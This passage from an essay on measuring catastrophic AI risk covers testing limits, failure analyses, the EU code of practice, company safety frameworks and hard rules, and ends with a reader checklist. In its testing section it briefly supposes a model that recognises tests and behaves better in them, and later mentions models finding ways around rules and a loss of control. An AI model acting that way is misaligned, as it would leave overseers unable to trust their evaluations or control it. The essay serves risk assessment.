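Compton may never have set such a limit. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical physicists, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and said that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities". The physicists had calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it at any temperature and would therefore die out.

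MIRI's engineer uses three in a million as a standard for AI and compares it with a 5% chance of extinction, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which is more than 10,000 times higher. The comparison is a fair way to ask how much risk people should accept, even if the story behind the standard is unreliable. But the physicists, if Bethe was right, didn't need a limit on probability because they had calculated that the disaster was physically impossible, and AI developers have no comparable calculation.

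### How much testing can prove

If a system has probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The operator's agents make 2,000 changes a year. To keep the yearly chance of a regional blackout below 1 in 1,000, the chance per change must be below 1 in 2 million. The table shows how many trials it would take to demonstrate this and other limits.

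| Limit | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 270 per mission | About 810 missions |
| 1 in 10,000 per task | 30,000 tasks |
| 1 in 2 million per change | 6 million changes |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

NASA flew the Space Shuttle only 135 times, too few to demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 270. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the risk to about 4.7/n, so demonstrating a risk of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials. If engineers fix the fault, they have changed the system, so strictly they should start counting again.

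Testing an AI agent on 30,000 tasks costs far less than making 30,000 flights. But people also use AI far more often than they fly. A service that handled a million tasks a day and just met a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks would still fail 100 times a day.

The 3/n rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Thirty thousand versions of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a few dozen different scenarios. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even millions of trials without a failure may reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

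Ricky Butler and George Finelli made a similar argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Running one computer for a billion hours takes about 114,000 years, and even 1,000 computers running at once would need 114 years. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

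The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no particular view about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should expect only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. By this reasoning, ten years without an AI catastrophe would by themselves justify only even odds of avoiding one in the next ten. Most people have other reasons to expect better odds, but they should explain those reasons.

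The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Manufacturers can instead follow a strict development process, in which they check the requirements, the design and the finished software against one another. They have to be more thorough where a failure would do more harm. This process is harder to apply to a learned system, because nobody wrote requirements for most of what it does.

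### Doubt about the analysis

A failure analysis can itself be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. They split the probability of a catastrophe into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(analysis sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(analysis flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

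Suppose a failure table implies a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the table is badly wrong and that the risk in that case is 1%. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the table's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the table is wrong. If the team refined its calculations until they gave 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

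American physicists made such a mistake with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. They expected it to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

Even if both 1% figures are guesses, this kind of doubt doesn't make every activity look dangerous, because the result also depends on the risk if the analysis is wrong. A badly flawed safety analysis of a toaster might lead to house fires, but it would hardly raise the chance of human extinction. Many experts think advanced AI could cause extinction, so the second 1% is harder to dismiss.

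An independent review that found and corrected half of all serious flaws would roughly halve the total risk. The operator's hardware would also reduce it, because it limits the size of a blackout even if the team has misjudged the agents. If a flawed analysis means a 1% risk, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be below about 1 in 3,300 to meet a limit of three in a million, and few analyses of a new technology deserve that much confidence.

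### The EU code and company frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to model how their most advanced systems could cause large-scale harm, estimate the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the estimate can be a probability distribution, a position in a risk matrix or just a word such as "moderate".

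The code also requires a safety margin, because a model may become more capable after the assessment, tests may not reveal everything it can do, and people may get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. But the code lets each company choose its own criteria instead of setting a limit like the FAA's, and readers can't compare a rating of "moderate" with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

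Companies' own frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In the 2025 versions that Ziosi and colleagues cite, reaching a threshold could lead Meta to stop developing a model or not release it, while at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggered stricter safeguards. These thresholds are hard rules about what a model can do, but they don't limit risk directly, because risk also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards work.

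Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to March 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that a low estimate of a risk could justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding could not. They also suspect that companies avoid publishing a figure for total risk because an honest one would discourage investors and alarm politicians.

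Those versions are old, but Ziosi and colleagues found much the same gap in February 2026. Companies judged risks one at a time and often gave no method for judging the total. It was also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release. In aviation, one catastrophic failure condition that breaks the rules is enough. Some other industries let a company offset a higher risk in one place with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

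Many AI companies also assess marginal risk, the amount a new model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. This can hide a gradual increase in total risk. If each model is only 20% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor will be about six times as risky as the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this.

### Combining hard rules with probabilities

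Touzet and colleagues reviewed five fields and found that all use both hard rules and probabilities. Nuclear regulators require a plant to survive certain accidents, however unlikely, such as a major break in a cooling pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. Engineers also estimate the probabilities of thousands of other accident sequences. Banks calculate how much they could lose on a bad day, and regulators also test whether the banks would survive a severe recession.

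The US Navy relies most on hard rules. Its SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines watertight, certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. Probabilities don't count towards certification because nobody can verify them this way. Engineers use them mainly for new technology that has no track record yet, such as lithium-ion batteries.

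Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the worst AI risks, whose probability they say must be zero. No proof can establish a probability of zero, since the proof or its assumptions could be wrong. They concede that today's AI systems can't provide such guarantees. The possible accidents are too varied to list, models can find ways around rules, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can prove.

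Companies can adopt hard rules for the equipment and people around a model before that research is done. A company could forbid any test of hacking ability unless its monitors are running and someone has checked them that day. OpenAI could have followed such a rule in July 2026 without estimating the chance of a break-in. Such rules are most useful when the harm would be irreversible and the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the risk exceeds a limit.

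A hard rule can also create new risks. After a storm, for example, staff may need to disconnect several districts at once, and the operator's hardware would prevent it. The operator needs to estimate how often this will happen to decide whether the rule needs an exception, but it still needs hard rules in case its estimates are wrong.

### Checks for a reader

For a failure table:

- Find out who made the list, and whether a second team or incident reports revealed anything missing.
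- Read the most severe rows first, whatever their ranking, and note any rescue that their severity ratings assume.
- Look for the evidence behind each occurrence and detection rating. A clean record proves little if there were few trials or the model could recognise them.
- Check that someone has tested the controls on the current version of the system.

For a single probability:

- Write down the event, the deadline and any conditions before comparing the number with another.
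- Ask who gave the estimates, how the question was worded and how widely the answers varied.
- Ask for the main routes to the catastrophe, and what evidence would raise or lower the number.

For either one, or both together:

- Find the limit, who set it, and whether they set it before seeing the result.
- If there is a total, check whether it covers overlapping risks, shared causes of failure and the chance that the analysis is wrong.
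- Find out which rules apply whatever the probability is, and whether the people who want to proceed can waive them.
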